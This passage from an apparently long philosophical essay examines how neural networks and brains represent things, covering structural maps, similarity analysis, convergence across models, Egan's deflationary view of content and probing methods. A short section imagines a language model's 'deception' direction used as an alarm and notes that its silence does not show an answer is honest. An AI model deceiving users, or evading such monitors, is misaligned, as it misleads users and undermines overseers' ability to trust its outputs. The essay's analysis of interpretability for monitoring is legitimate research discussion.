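| Paris–Warsaw | 1,370 km | 3.61 |
| Madrid–Berlin | 1,870 km | 4.47 |
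| Madrid–Warsaw | 2,290 km | 5.83 |

Both columns put the six pairs in the same order. If R and S both mean "are closer together than", the function that takes each pair of activations to its pair of cities is an isomorphism. The match is worse for exact distances, since one unit of distance between activations corresponds to 350 km for Madrid and Paris but about 420 km for Madrid and Berlin. So when a researcher says that a network contains a map, we need to know which relations the map preserves.

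Now suppose that "Warsaw" produced (1, 2) instead, which is closer to Paris than to Berlin. We would say that the network had misplaced Warsaw, but we couldn't infer this from the arrangement of the points alone, because the same arrangement would be a good map of some other four places. The point is a misplaced Warsaw only if something else, such as the word that produces it, already determines which city it stands for. Williams notes that some defenders of the view think only structural correspondence can ground representation, while others think correlation can too. This example seems to favour the second position.

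### Why a match isn't enough

Structural matches are easy to find. If red, green and blue are all equally different from one another, and three activations are equally far apart, there are six ways to pair the activations with the colours, and all six preserve the distances. The same activations also match any three towns at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Williams imagines that distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances among some asteroids in a distant galaxy. If matching were enough for representation, the frog would represent the asteroids. The mechanistic view had a similar problem, since with unrestricted mappings a network implements every algorithm for its task.

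Most defenders therefore add that the system must exploit the match. Drawing on Shea, Williams divides this into two requirements. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the states. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their shades might match some pattern in the environment, but the match would fail this requirement because nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Second, the system's success at its task must depend on how good the match is. This excludes the asteroids even if the frog's brain responds to distances among its own patterns of activity. Place cells may meet both requirements. In some models of route planning, the brain runs the place-cell network "offline" and uses the connections between cells to find the shortest route to a goal. If those connections matched the maze poorly, the rat would choose worse routes.

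Structural correspondence looks like a good answer to Ramsey's job description challenge, since the rat succeeds partly because its place cells match the maze. In their *Editors' introduction* to a special issue of the journal *Theoria*, Artiga and Martínez (2025) describe the hope that structure will separate genuine representations from causal relays, but they think it is far from clear that it can.

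Exploitation also helps with an objection about symmetry. If the place cells match the maze one to one, the maze matches the place cells equally well, yet the maze doesn't represent the rat's brain. The reply is that use has a direction even where resemblance has none. The rat uses its place cells to get around the maze, and nothing in the maze uses the corridors to find out about the cells. (A neuroscientist could use a plan of the maze to predict which cells will excite each other. The plan would then represent the cells, but only for the neuroscientist.)

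The more an account relies on exploitation to explain content, though, the less clear it is what structure contributes. In a paper that Artiga and Martínez summarise, Mann uses information theory to ask whether structure gives a system anything new. A set of states can carry more information with its organisation than without it, but some unstructured set could always carry just as much. Mann suggests that the important difference may be how hard a problem is to solve with each kind of representation. For example, a lookup table of the distances between 100 cities needs 4,950 entries, whereas a flat map needs two coordinates for each city, or 200 numbers. Adding another city takes 100 new table entries but only two new coordinates.

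The philosopher Corey Maley argues, in a paper introduced on The Brains Blog, that structural representation and analog representation are the same kind of representation. An analog representation, as people usually understand it, represents one quantity with another, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer represents temperature. The possible heights have the same order as the temperatures, so the function from heights to temperatures is a homomorphism. Maley grants that his thesis may seem implausible given the typical examples. A map shows many places at once, while a thermometer shows one temperature at a time and matches the structure of temperatures only across its possible heights. The network with four cities is like the thermometer, because it processes one name at a time and its "map" consists of activations it *could* have.

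If Maley is right, a single direction along which activation rises steadily with longitude could be a structural representation. This makes the view easy to apply to networks. But a cell that fires faster as a fly comes closer would also have the right structure, which blurs the contrast between maps and mere detectors that was supposed to answer Ramsey.

### Comparing similarity matrices

A network layer and a brain area have different numbers of parts, and nobody knows which unit should correspond to which neuron. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues described in 2008, avoids this problem by comparing distances. A researcher presents the same n items to both systems and records their responses. For each system, the distances between each pair of responses form an n × n table, called a similarity or dissimilarity matrix, with n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries.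 The researcher then correlates the entries of the two matrices, often by rank. One of the matrices can instead describe the items themselves. In the table of cities, for example, the ranks of the six ground distances and the six activation distances correlate perfectly.

A high correlation shows that two systems treat roughly the same pairs of items as similar, but the systems can still disagree a lot. Suppose the items are ten animals and ten vehicles, and both systems put every animal–vehicle pair further apart than any pair within a category. Even if they otherwise order the pairs at random, we should expect a rank correlation of about 0.75.

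A high correlation also doesn't determine what the states represent. Two networks that both place cows at night among horses can have identical matrices, whether their states represent horses or "horses or cows at night". *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues on these grounds that comparing matrices can't solve the disjunction problem. In another paper from the *Theoria* issue, Mamak and Miłkowski defend a more favourable view of models based on RSA, on which cognitive systems exploit the information that structural similarities provide. The correlation alone can't establish whether a particular system does so.

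### Colours and places in language models

Researchers found simple structure in earlier language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and got roughly the vector for "queen". In 2021, Abdou and colleagues looked for a colour map in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained on text. They gave the models prompts containing colour words and compared the activations with CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system for colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. Williams, who reviews these studies, describes the match as modest but statistically significant.

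Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from the activations of LLaMA-2 and Pythia models. Along certain dimensions, the activations for a prompt that mentioned an event fell between those for earlier and later events. Activations for places followed a similar pattern.

These matches don't show that the models exploit them, but two experiments come closer to showing this. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how models name a country's capital. For Poland, certain layers added a particular vector to the activation, and without it the model would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed other countries often moved it towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China, but had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams cautiously suggests that later layers may be sensitive to the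 offset between a country and its capital, which would meet the first requirement for exploitation.

In the other experiment, published in 2023, Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They pushed the activation for a city towards or away from where the probe implied it should be. Pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing it closer helped a little. This is some evidence that success depends on the match, although pushing an activation away could also hurt performance for unrelated reasons.

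### A map of the world or of words

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a worry like Harnad's about models trained only on text. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers and learns from statistics alone to continue their conversation. It can send sensible messages about coconuts, but Bender and Koller think it cannot connect the word with the fruit. Anders Søgaard has appealed to structural correspondence in reply. If a model's internal states are arranged like things in the world, they may represent those things even if the model has had no direct contact with them.

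Williams thinks this is possible but that the match alone doesn't establish it. People tend to use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so their use of colour words may itself mirror the relations among colours. A model that exploited a match with those patterns of use would have a map of colour words, and would match the colours themselves only as a by-product. Williams and colleagues, including Søgaard, similarly say that interpretability researchers should ask, among other things, whether language models represent real-world entities or only facts about patterns of word use.

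To separate the two possibilities, Williams proposes looking for cases where patterns of word use don't match the facts. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", even though Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. A researcher could adjust a layer's activations to better fit either the real capitals or the word statistics, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

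The right measure of performance depends on training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still says "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict text, but fails if its task is to give true answers. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams thinks training on human feedback can give a model the second task. A model without such training might still use a map of the world as an intermediate step in predicting text, for instance to work out what someone bad at geography would write.

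Chen and colleagues' experiment is incomplete by this standard. They scored models that had only learned to predict text by whether the answers were true, and they didn't test whether the models' internal states matched word statistics instead. The first problem seems minor for questions like which country Tokyo is in, where the true answer is probably also the most likely text. The second is more serious, because a map of word use would often put cities near the right countries too.

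### Do different models form the same map?

If models trained on different kinds of data developed the same internal structure, this might be evidence that the structure comes from the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". On this view, images and text are both projections of one underlying world, like the shadows on the wall in Plato's allegory of the cave, which gives the hypothesis its name. As models are trained on more data and more tasks, fewer internal structures work for all of them, so the models should become more alike.

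They measured agreement mainly by neighbour overlap. For each item i, let N_A(i) be the k items closest to it in model A, and N_B(i) the k closest in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions, and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

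The agreement was far from complete. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on 1,024 of these pairs and found an overlap of 0.135 for k = 10. On average, an image and its caption shared about 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance.

Work from 2026 has narrowed the hypothesis, though researchers disagree about how much. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some scores rise with model size even when two representations are unrelated. One cause is width. With d dimensions and n items, the chance level of centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares all pairs of items, grows roughly in proportion to d/n. The other cause is depth, because researchers usually report the best match among all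 pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recomputed the best match each time, and counted only the part of the real score above a level that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

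*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a measure meant to be global while ignoring exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. After the same correction, agreement on the links also rose with model size. Agreement on distances was much weaker. When the scoring was changed so that a shared link counted for only about 0.4 if the models' distances differed by 10%, both the local and the global scores fell to less than 40% of their original values.

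But the tree may capture less global structure than it seems to, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. They also questioned the correction that Gröger and colleagues used. The chance level of a best match rises with the effective number of dimensions, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA scores still changed with language-model size in the same direction as the original scores. It therefore remains open whether overall geometry is converging.

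Koepke and colleagues made a different criticism, about the number of items. In a small collection, a photograph of a car and its caption may share a neighbour only because the collection contains no other cars. In a larger one, the photograph's nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the caption's nearest neighbour in the language model is about the same make. With 15 million items, overlap among the ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) fell to 0.008. Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than ten out of 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall. When k was always 1% of the collection, overlap stayed stable. Their reply seems right, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so a finer test doesn't by itself explain why images and text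 agree so little. The evidence that vision and language models share broad categories is much stronger than the evidence that they share a detailed map.

The trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that better scores on reasoning and knowledge tests did not predict closer agreement with DINOv2 in the way the earlier trend implied. The trend partly held for tests closer to text prediction. In 2026, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* reported evidence of convergence among networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, with limits that depend on their architecture.

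Even strong convergence would not settle what the models' representations are about. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus about what the models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical structure of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, since representations can become more alike by representing the same structure more accurately, as maps of a city do.

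A harder problem is that the models may agree because people's shared interests shaped both sets of training data. DINOv2 learned from images rather than captions, so its agreement with a language model can't come from word statistics alone. But people chose what to photograph as well as what to write about. If they often photograph and write about horses in fields, a vision model and a language model may both associate horses with fields, regardless of where horses actually spend their time.

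## The deflationary view: content as an explanatory gloss

The views discussed so far all assume that some fact settles what an internal state represents. The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that facts about a system's history, causal organisation or structure constrain the answer but never settle it. In her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, she treats the states as real causes and their content as a description that researchers choose for a purpose.

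Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, reduces the view to three claims:

- We can treat a state as a representation without supposing that a special relation connects it to what it represents.
- Content is not essential to a state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
- People always attribute content for some practical purpose.

In the comments on the Brains Blog's *Symposium* about the book, Egan allows that all sorts of relations may hold between Paris and a brain state, and that some give us reason to say the state represents Paris. In her first claim, she denies only that any of them *is* the relation of representing. Researchers also can't attribute whatever content they like. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan says we could interpret a system's states as representing share prices only if the states tracked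 the market.

### A machine that adds

Egan's simplest example is a physical system that can add. Such a device might have two input wires and one output wire, with a tenth of a volt standing for each unit. If the inputs are at 0.21 and 0.29 volts, the device drives its output to about 0.5 volts.

Two mappings turn this into addition. The first, which Egan calls the realization function, groups physical states that make no difference to the process, so that 0.19 and 0.21 volts count as the same state. The resulting states are the vehicles. The second, the interpretation function, assigns each vehicle a number. If we call this function f, the device adds if

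f(s₃) = f(s₁) + f(s₂)

whenever input states s₁ and s₂ cause output state s₃. In our example, f assigns the numbers 2, 3 and 5.

Egan calls these numbers the states' mathematical content. She sees little point in asking whether the first wire *really* represents the number 2. The numbers are useful because they compactly describe what causes what. If each of the two inputs can stand for any number from 0 to 99, one equation replaces a list of 10,000 transitions.

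The equation doesn't specify what the numbers stand for. We will say that the output represents the number of visitors if we connect the inputs to turnstiles at two doors of a museum, and rainfall if we connect them to two rain gauges. The device goes through the same states either way. Egan calls this second kind of content, which concerns the task at hand, cognitive content. Many philosophers have assumed that a representation has its content essentially, which Egan takes to mean that it would be a different type of state if its content were different. The adder doesn't fit that assumption, since engineers would describe it as the same machine in both places.

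### Marr's edge detector

David Marr's 1982 theory of early vision is a more realistic case. It tries to explain how a visual system finds the edges of objects from the light falling on the eye. Egan separates the explanation into parts, and only the last part mentions representing an edge.

**The function.** The system takes in the light intensity at each point of an image, smooths out noise, and measures how the intensity changes from point to point. The table shows a simplified version for eight points in a row. To smooth the row, we replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. We then add each smoothed value's two neighbours and subtract twice the value itself. (The row continues unchanged at both ends.)

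| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Result | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The result switches from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, exactly where the light changes. For a two-dimensional image, the function is

∇²(G ∗ I)

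where I is the intensity at each point, G ∗ I is a local average weighted by a bell-shaped curve, and ∇² adds up the second derivatives in the two directions. Mathematicians call this the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

**The algorithm.** A system can compute the same function in different ways. It could smooth the row and then compare neighbours, as we did, or it could work in one pass, adding the original intensities two places to the left and right of each point, subtracting twice the point's own intensity, and dividing by 4. At point 4 this gives (10 + 50 − 20)/4 = 10, as before. A complete theory would specify which algorithm the visual system uses and which cells carry it out.

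This computation is useful to an animal because, in its normal environment, sharp changes in light usually come from the edges of objects. The function and the algorithm alone don't explain this usefulness, so the theory also needs such facts about the environment, which Egan calls its ecological component.

Researchers then say that the state produced by the sign change "represents an edge". Egan calls this an intentional gloss, where "intentional" means "to do with being about something". The function, the algorithm and the ecological facts make up what she calls the theory proper, and she thinks they already explain why the animal succeeds. For example, it stops at the edge of a cliff because the edge changed the light, the change drove certain cells, and those cells affected its legs.

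The gloss still has several uses. One is to sort the system's responses into accurate ones and mistakes. A sharp shadow on flat ground can produce the same row of intensities as a real edge, and the cells will then respond to both in the same way. If the state represents an edge, the response to the shadow is a mistake. Orlandi (2026) notes in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of the book, that we might instead say the state represents a discontinuity in the light, which would make the same response accurate. On Egan's view, a researcher explaining how animals avoid cliffs has reason to prefer the edge description, and one explaining how the cells filter an image has reason to prefer the light description.

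The gloss also connects the theory to the question it was meant to answer, which is how an animal sees where things are. That connection isn't obvious when the theory is stated only in terms of intensities and cells. Talk of edges makes it clear, and also helps researchers track which events in the world lead to which changes inside the system. The gloss can even come before the theory. Marr wrote of a structure called EDGE, and a researcher can use such a name as a placeholder while investigating what the structure is and how it works.

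On this view, the right description of the cow at night depends on what we want to explain. If it is how the network sorts animals, we can say that its horse direction misrepresents the cow. If it is which patterns in a photograph activate the direction, "horse or cow at night" may be the better description. Egan explains the long dispute over the frog's prey detector in the same way. In *Content is pragmatic*, she argues that Shea's theory arrives at definite contents only by relying on what researchers want to explain. The drawback of the deflationary view is that the network can no longer be wrong by its own standards, a possibility that many philosophers wanted a theory of content to account for.

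### Why this isn't fictionalism

Egan denies that representations are a useful fiction, though someone who thinks content is a useful description might conclude that they are. According to Orlandi, fictionalists treat talk of representation much as scientists treat the picture of subatomic particles as tiny planets. Egan objects that vehicles can cause things, whereas fictional objects can't. She compares vehicles to genes. Biologists group together chemical structures that help produce the same proteins, ignoring many of their other properties, and nobody infers from this that genes are fictional.

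The book compares the gloss to measurement. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical property, without implying that the property is itself a number. We could have used 68°F instead. Egan also applies the analogy to two people whose brains are physically identical but whose surroundings contain different liquids that look like water. She says that we can pick out the same brain state by either liquid, just as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that the two temperature readings refer to one property, while the names of the liquids refer to two different substances. The analogy is imperfect, but this doesn't seem to damage Egan's main point. She needs only the brain state to be the same, and anyone who thinks the surroundings help determine which state it is would have to argue for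 that separately.

Egan rejects part of Ramsey's job description challenge. Ramsey wanted to know what a state does *as* a representation, beyond passing a signal along. For Egan, a theory posits representations if it identifies states that play a causal role in some cognitive capacity and assigns them contents. Without the contents, they would be mere causal relays. She accepts that this may look like explaining representation away, but says that good scientific explanations often do this. Biochemistry explained life without finding the vital force that people had expected. On this view, content adds nothing to the causes a theory identifies, though it may add a good deal to our understanding of them.

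Enactivists such as Hutto and Myin think this concedes their main point. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if the deflationists' arguments work, we have reason to think some cognition has no content. Egan sees her view as an alternative to theirs, because she keeps content in the gloss. Both sides leave content out of the causal explanation, so they disagree less than their labels suggest. They differ over whether scientists should keep talking about content.

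### What representational talk does for scientists

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, takes the interest in purposes further. Richmond thinks philosophers should question the assumption that explanations in terms of representation work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain. Philosophers usually notice that these explanations are common and often successful, make that assumption, and then try to define the property. But a concept can help scientists in ways other than referring to a property, and we can study those ways directly.

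Richmond proposes that talk of representation lets us project the structure of one domain onto another. If you found a strange computer on a beach, you might treat its voltages as 1s and 0s and some of its circuits as AND-gates. This would help you choose which models to try, describe the circuits conveniently, and identify which part of the machine each part of a model had to match.

The model doesn't have to be mathematical. The Antikythera mechanism is an ancient Greek geared device for calculating the positions of the Sun and Moon. Researchers say that one part, a pin that slides in a slot, represents the lunar inequality, a variation in the Moon's apparent motion. When they disagree about what the part represents, they are disagreeing about which astronomical relationship best models how it moves. Richmond says this work doesn't depend on whether the device represents the Moon in a philosophically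 rigorous sense.

That seems right about how researchers came to understand the gears. But the example favors the proposal, because somebody built the device to track the Moon, so researchers could reasonably expect astronomy to fit. Nobody designed the brain, and a projection that helps us think about it could still be wrong about its causes. Richmond, who calls the proposal realist, can reply that a model succeeds only if the parts of the brain behave as it requires. But then we have to test whether they do, and can't rely only on a researcher's sense that the model is illuminating.

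### Identifying the vehicles

Egan's view requires that we can identify the vehicles without first saying what they represent. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that neuroscientists can do this. To find a vehicle, researchers look for neural signals that correlate with something they take to be the content, such as the start of a cue. They guess at a computation, then revise the vehicle, the content and the computation together. For example, they might first take the vehicle to be a cell's firing rate, then decide that it is the timing of the spikes or the activity of a whole population. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too central to this process to be outside the theory. They expect Egan's view to end up as either realism about content or the view that vehicles also depend on our purposes.

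In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that researchers need a stimulus or behaviour to correlate the signals with. She calls this an experimental variable and includes its relation to the vehicle in the theory proper. In her view, the variable helps determine content but is not itself content. She also accepts that a guess about content can help researchers discover a vehicle, though they can describe the vehicle without the guess once they have found it. She adds that scientists want theories that hold in any environment, including those where the original gloss would make no sense.

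This seems a good reply to the argument about discovery. We can find the horse direction by comparing photographs of horses with other photographs, and then specify it completely by its coordinates. A harder version of the problem is that a layer's activations have infinitely many directions, and a researcher who had sorted the same photographs by background would have picked out a different one. To be a realist about vehicles, Egan needs some directions to have a special role in the network itself, perhaps because later layers read along them. If none do, which vehicles we find may depend on our interests as much as their content does.

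Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, finds a related problem in the mathematical content. An electronic gate whose output is low only when both inputs are low computes OR if we read high voltage as 1, because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. If we read low voltage as 1, the same gate computes AND. The gate could be connected to pressure sensors on the left and right of a robot's hand. In one arrangement, pressure makes the voltage high and a high output moves the arm, so the arm moves when either side touches something. In another, pressure makes the voltage low and a low output moves the arm, so the arm moves only when both sides touch something. The gate is the same in both arrangements, but OR explains the first and AND explains the second.

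Shagrir thinks the obvious explanation is that the voltages represent different things. If so, content helps to determine what the system computes, and if content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too. Egan could answer that the two arrangements differ in their wiring, which we can describe without mentioning content. One sensor raises the voltage when something touches it and the other lowers it. But this answer is hard to reconcile with her description of the mathematical part of a theory as neutral about the environment, because here we can't choose between OR and AND without looking outside the gate.

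### Whether content does any explaining

Against Egan, the philosopher William Bechtel argues that much of the neuroscientific research on how rats navigate aims to find out what cells represent, so content can't be a gloss on it. Egan replies that researchers were trying to find out which places, or which directions of the head, make a cell fire, and how the firing affects the rat's behaviour. She says that once they know this, they learn nothing new from the claim that the cell represents the place.

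Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards for when content belongs in the theory proper and tries to find a case that meets them. The standards require that researchers use content to distinguish kinds of states, and that something other than the researchers' convenience determines it.

Heemskerk discusses a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of cells in macaque monkeys that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and looked for the combinations that varied most. The first combination mixed the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They kept 25 such dimensions for shape and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture and colour, so 50 numbers described each face. A cell's response depended on a dot product, the same kind of weighted sum that measures how far an activation lies along a direction.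 Each weight describes how strongly the cell responds to one dimension of the face. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that both kinds compute the same function, a dot product, so Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by their content.

It isn't clear that the function is the same. If we consider only face width and skin tone, and a face has the values (3, 5), a cell with weights (1, 0) gives 3 and a cell with weights (0, 1) gives 5. The cells perform the same type of operation but compute different functions of the face. Heemskerk anticipates this and replies that the mathematics doesn't explain why a cell has those weights or what they have to do with recognising faces, and that we also need to know that the first number measures face width. Egan could agree and say that this is a fact about what the cell's firing varies with, which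 she already includes in the ecological component.

Heemskerk's stronger point is that content is narrower than whatever a cell's firing varies with. It includes only what earlier stages can detect and later stages can use. A neuron might fire 50 times a second for green and 100 for blue, in a brain whose other neurons treat anything above 50 as 50. A researcher with an electrode could then tell the colours apart even though the brain couldn't. This limit comes from the system, not from what researchers find convenient. Heemskerk infers that changing content that met this limit would change either how well the system does its task or how it does it.

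The limit rules out many candidates, and including it would improve Egan's account. But it doesn't distinguish between two properties that always occur together and affect every stage in the same way, and Egan uses such cases to argue for the role of purposes. Heemskerk considers any remaining indeterminacy harmless. Orlandi similarly argues that even if we can't specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, we needn't conclude that they represent nothing or that our interests decide what they represent. Both sides accept that the facts exclude most contents and leave a few. They disagree about whether the remaining indeterminacy is a small imprecision in a real relation or a sign that there was no such relation.

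Heemskerk also concedes that saying these cells represent *faces* is a gloss, because Chang and Tsao defined "shape" precisely enough to test but gave no such definition of "face".

A reader of Egan's precis raises a more general objection. A detector's activity correlates with countless things, and to pick out the relevant ones we must already have some idea of what the system is doing. Even "prey-catching mechanism" is an interpretation, since we could describe the same events in a frog purely as chemistry. Egan replies that researchers do begin with a capacity described in terms of content, such as knowing where an object is, but that it doesn't follow that their explanation has to use such terms. This is surely correct about explanation in general. For example, a doctor can start from a patient's complaint of feeling feverish and explain it by describing bacteria, without mentioning feelings.

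The objection does show that the theory proper is less self-sufficient than it first appears. Egan says it explains the system's *success*, but what counts as success depends on how we describe the task. We can describe catching a fly or stopping at a cliff without mentioning content, but we can't do the same for seeing that there is a cliff, or at least not obviously. For a task like that, the theory's causal account may explain everything that happens, but we also need the gloss to answer our original question.

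### Applying the view to a feature label

Egan's examples come mostly from brains, but her account also covers artificial networks. A pattern of activation among a network's hidden units can be a representation if it helps produce the behaviour being explained and a theorist assigns it a content. We can therefore ask what would follow if interpretability researchers' labels for features were glosses.

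Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model that is highly active for 90 of 100 stories in which a character lies, and for only 5 of 100 other stories. When they suppress this direction, the rate at which the model continues the first kind of story with a lie falls from 60% to 20%. They label the direction "deception". To see what the label contributes, we can replace it with a serial number, say 4017, and keep all the measurements.

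We can still make most of the useful predictions. We should expect direction 4017 to be active for about nine in ten stories like the ones tested, and suppressing it to reduce the number of lies in similar stories. These predictions rely on what the direction varies with and what it does, both of which belong to the theory proper. A company could even use the direction as an alarm, as long as it had measured how often the alarm is right on the kind of text the model will process in use.

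The label can still be bad. If the direction turned out to be active for any story containing the word "secret", "deception" would describe it poorly, just as "share prices" would poorly describe a state that doesn't track the market.

The word "deception" covers much more than the researchers tested, including forged invoices and the model's own false answers to users. We can't predict how direction 4017 will respond to these from what we know about it. The label is a good reason to run the tests, because it works as a placeholder, as EDGE did for Marr, but it isn't evidence of how they will turn out. So a low activation while the model answers a question wouldn't justify calling the answer honest.

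Some statements about errors would need rewording. If the direction is strongly active for a story about a surprise party, we might say that the model mistakes surprise parties for deception. On Egan's view, this isn't a discovery about the model, because the same activation is correct if we label the direction "keeping something from someone". The company can still call it a false alarm, because it judges the activation by its own purpose.

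The suppression experiment supports the claim that the model wrote a lie because this direction was active. On the deflationary view, saying that the direction represented deception adds no further cause. For the same reason, finding directions labelled "deception" in two models wouldn't show that the models have the same kind of internal state. We would have to compare what activates the two directions and what they do.

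If Egan is wrong and, for example, a teleosemantic view is right, there could be a fact about whether the direction's response to the surprise party is an error. Researchers might find that fact by studying the model's training, but they couldn't predict from it how the direction will respond to forged invoices, so they would still need the same tests.

### Deflationism about language-model minds

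In debates about AI, "deflationism" often refers to a different thesis. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use it for the view that language models have no mental states, so attributing beliefs, desires or understanding to them is always a mistake. They examine two arguments for this view. The first is that a model fails tasks it should pass if it really had the capacity in question. The second is that we can explain the model's behaviour by how it came about, without appealing to mental states.

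Grzankowski and colleagues find neither argument decisive. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may do so because it receives the word in chunks, without direct access to the letters, which is more like a problem with perception than with reasoning. They instead defend the modest view that our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots gives us some reason to think the attributions are right, although we should be more careful about attributing consciousness.

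None of this counts for or against Egan's view. Her claim about content applies to human brains as much as to language models, so it gives no special reason to deny that models have minds. Someone could accept it and still say that a chatbot believes Paris is in France in the same sense that people do. Someone could also reject it, holding that a direction inside the chatbot represents Paris regardless of anyone's purposes, and still deny that the chatbot believes anything.

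## Evidence from decoding: what can be read out of activations

Researchers who claim that a network represents the state of a game board, or the truth of a sentence, usually begin by trying to decode that property from the network's activations. If they succeed, the activations carry information about the property, which is the first of Harding's three criteria. Many then conclude that the network represents the property, but almost all theories of content require more than accurate decoding.

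### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a layer's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a layer of the animal-photograph network encodes the presence of a field. The researcher labels 2,000 photographs "field" or "no field", runs each one through the network, and records the layer's activation vector h. The researcher then trains the probe on 1,600 of these vectors and their labels, keeping the network's weights fixed. The probe's score is the share of the other 400 vectors that it labels correctly.

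The simplest probe is linear:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

Each row of A gives the weights for one label's weighted sum, b adds a constant to each sum, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. Harding explains that training adjusts the probe to minimize its cross-entropy. With one correct label per photograph, cross-entropy is the average of −ln(probability of the correct label). A photograph contributes 0.11 before averaging if the probe gives its correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. When there are only two labels, a trained linear probe amounts to a direction and a threshold.

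A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. If 70% of the photographs show no field, a probe that ignores the activations and always outputs "no field" will be about 70% accurate.

A probe with a hidden layer can find information that a linear probe misses, but it may also compute features that the network doesn't represent. A large enough probe could learn to recognise fields from the pixels of a photograph, but this wouldn't show that the pixels represent fields. The same problem could arise with any layer that preserves the information in the input. A linear probe can compute less on its own, but it misses non-linear codes because, like the linear maps used to match algorithms to networks, it finds only what a unit in the next layer could read in one step.

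### Part of speech, with a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn for itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence around it. Probes trained on these vectors could very accurately assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. But a probe might just identify the word "walk" from the vector and learn that "walk" is usually a verb.

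Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it keeps in every sentence. For example, "cat" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
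|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could also memorise almost any tags. Even the linear probe memorised many of them.

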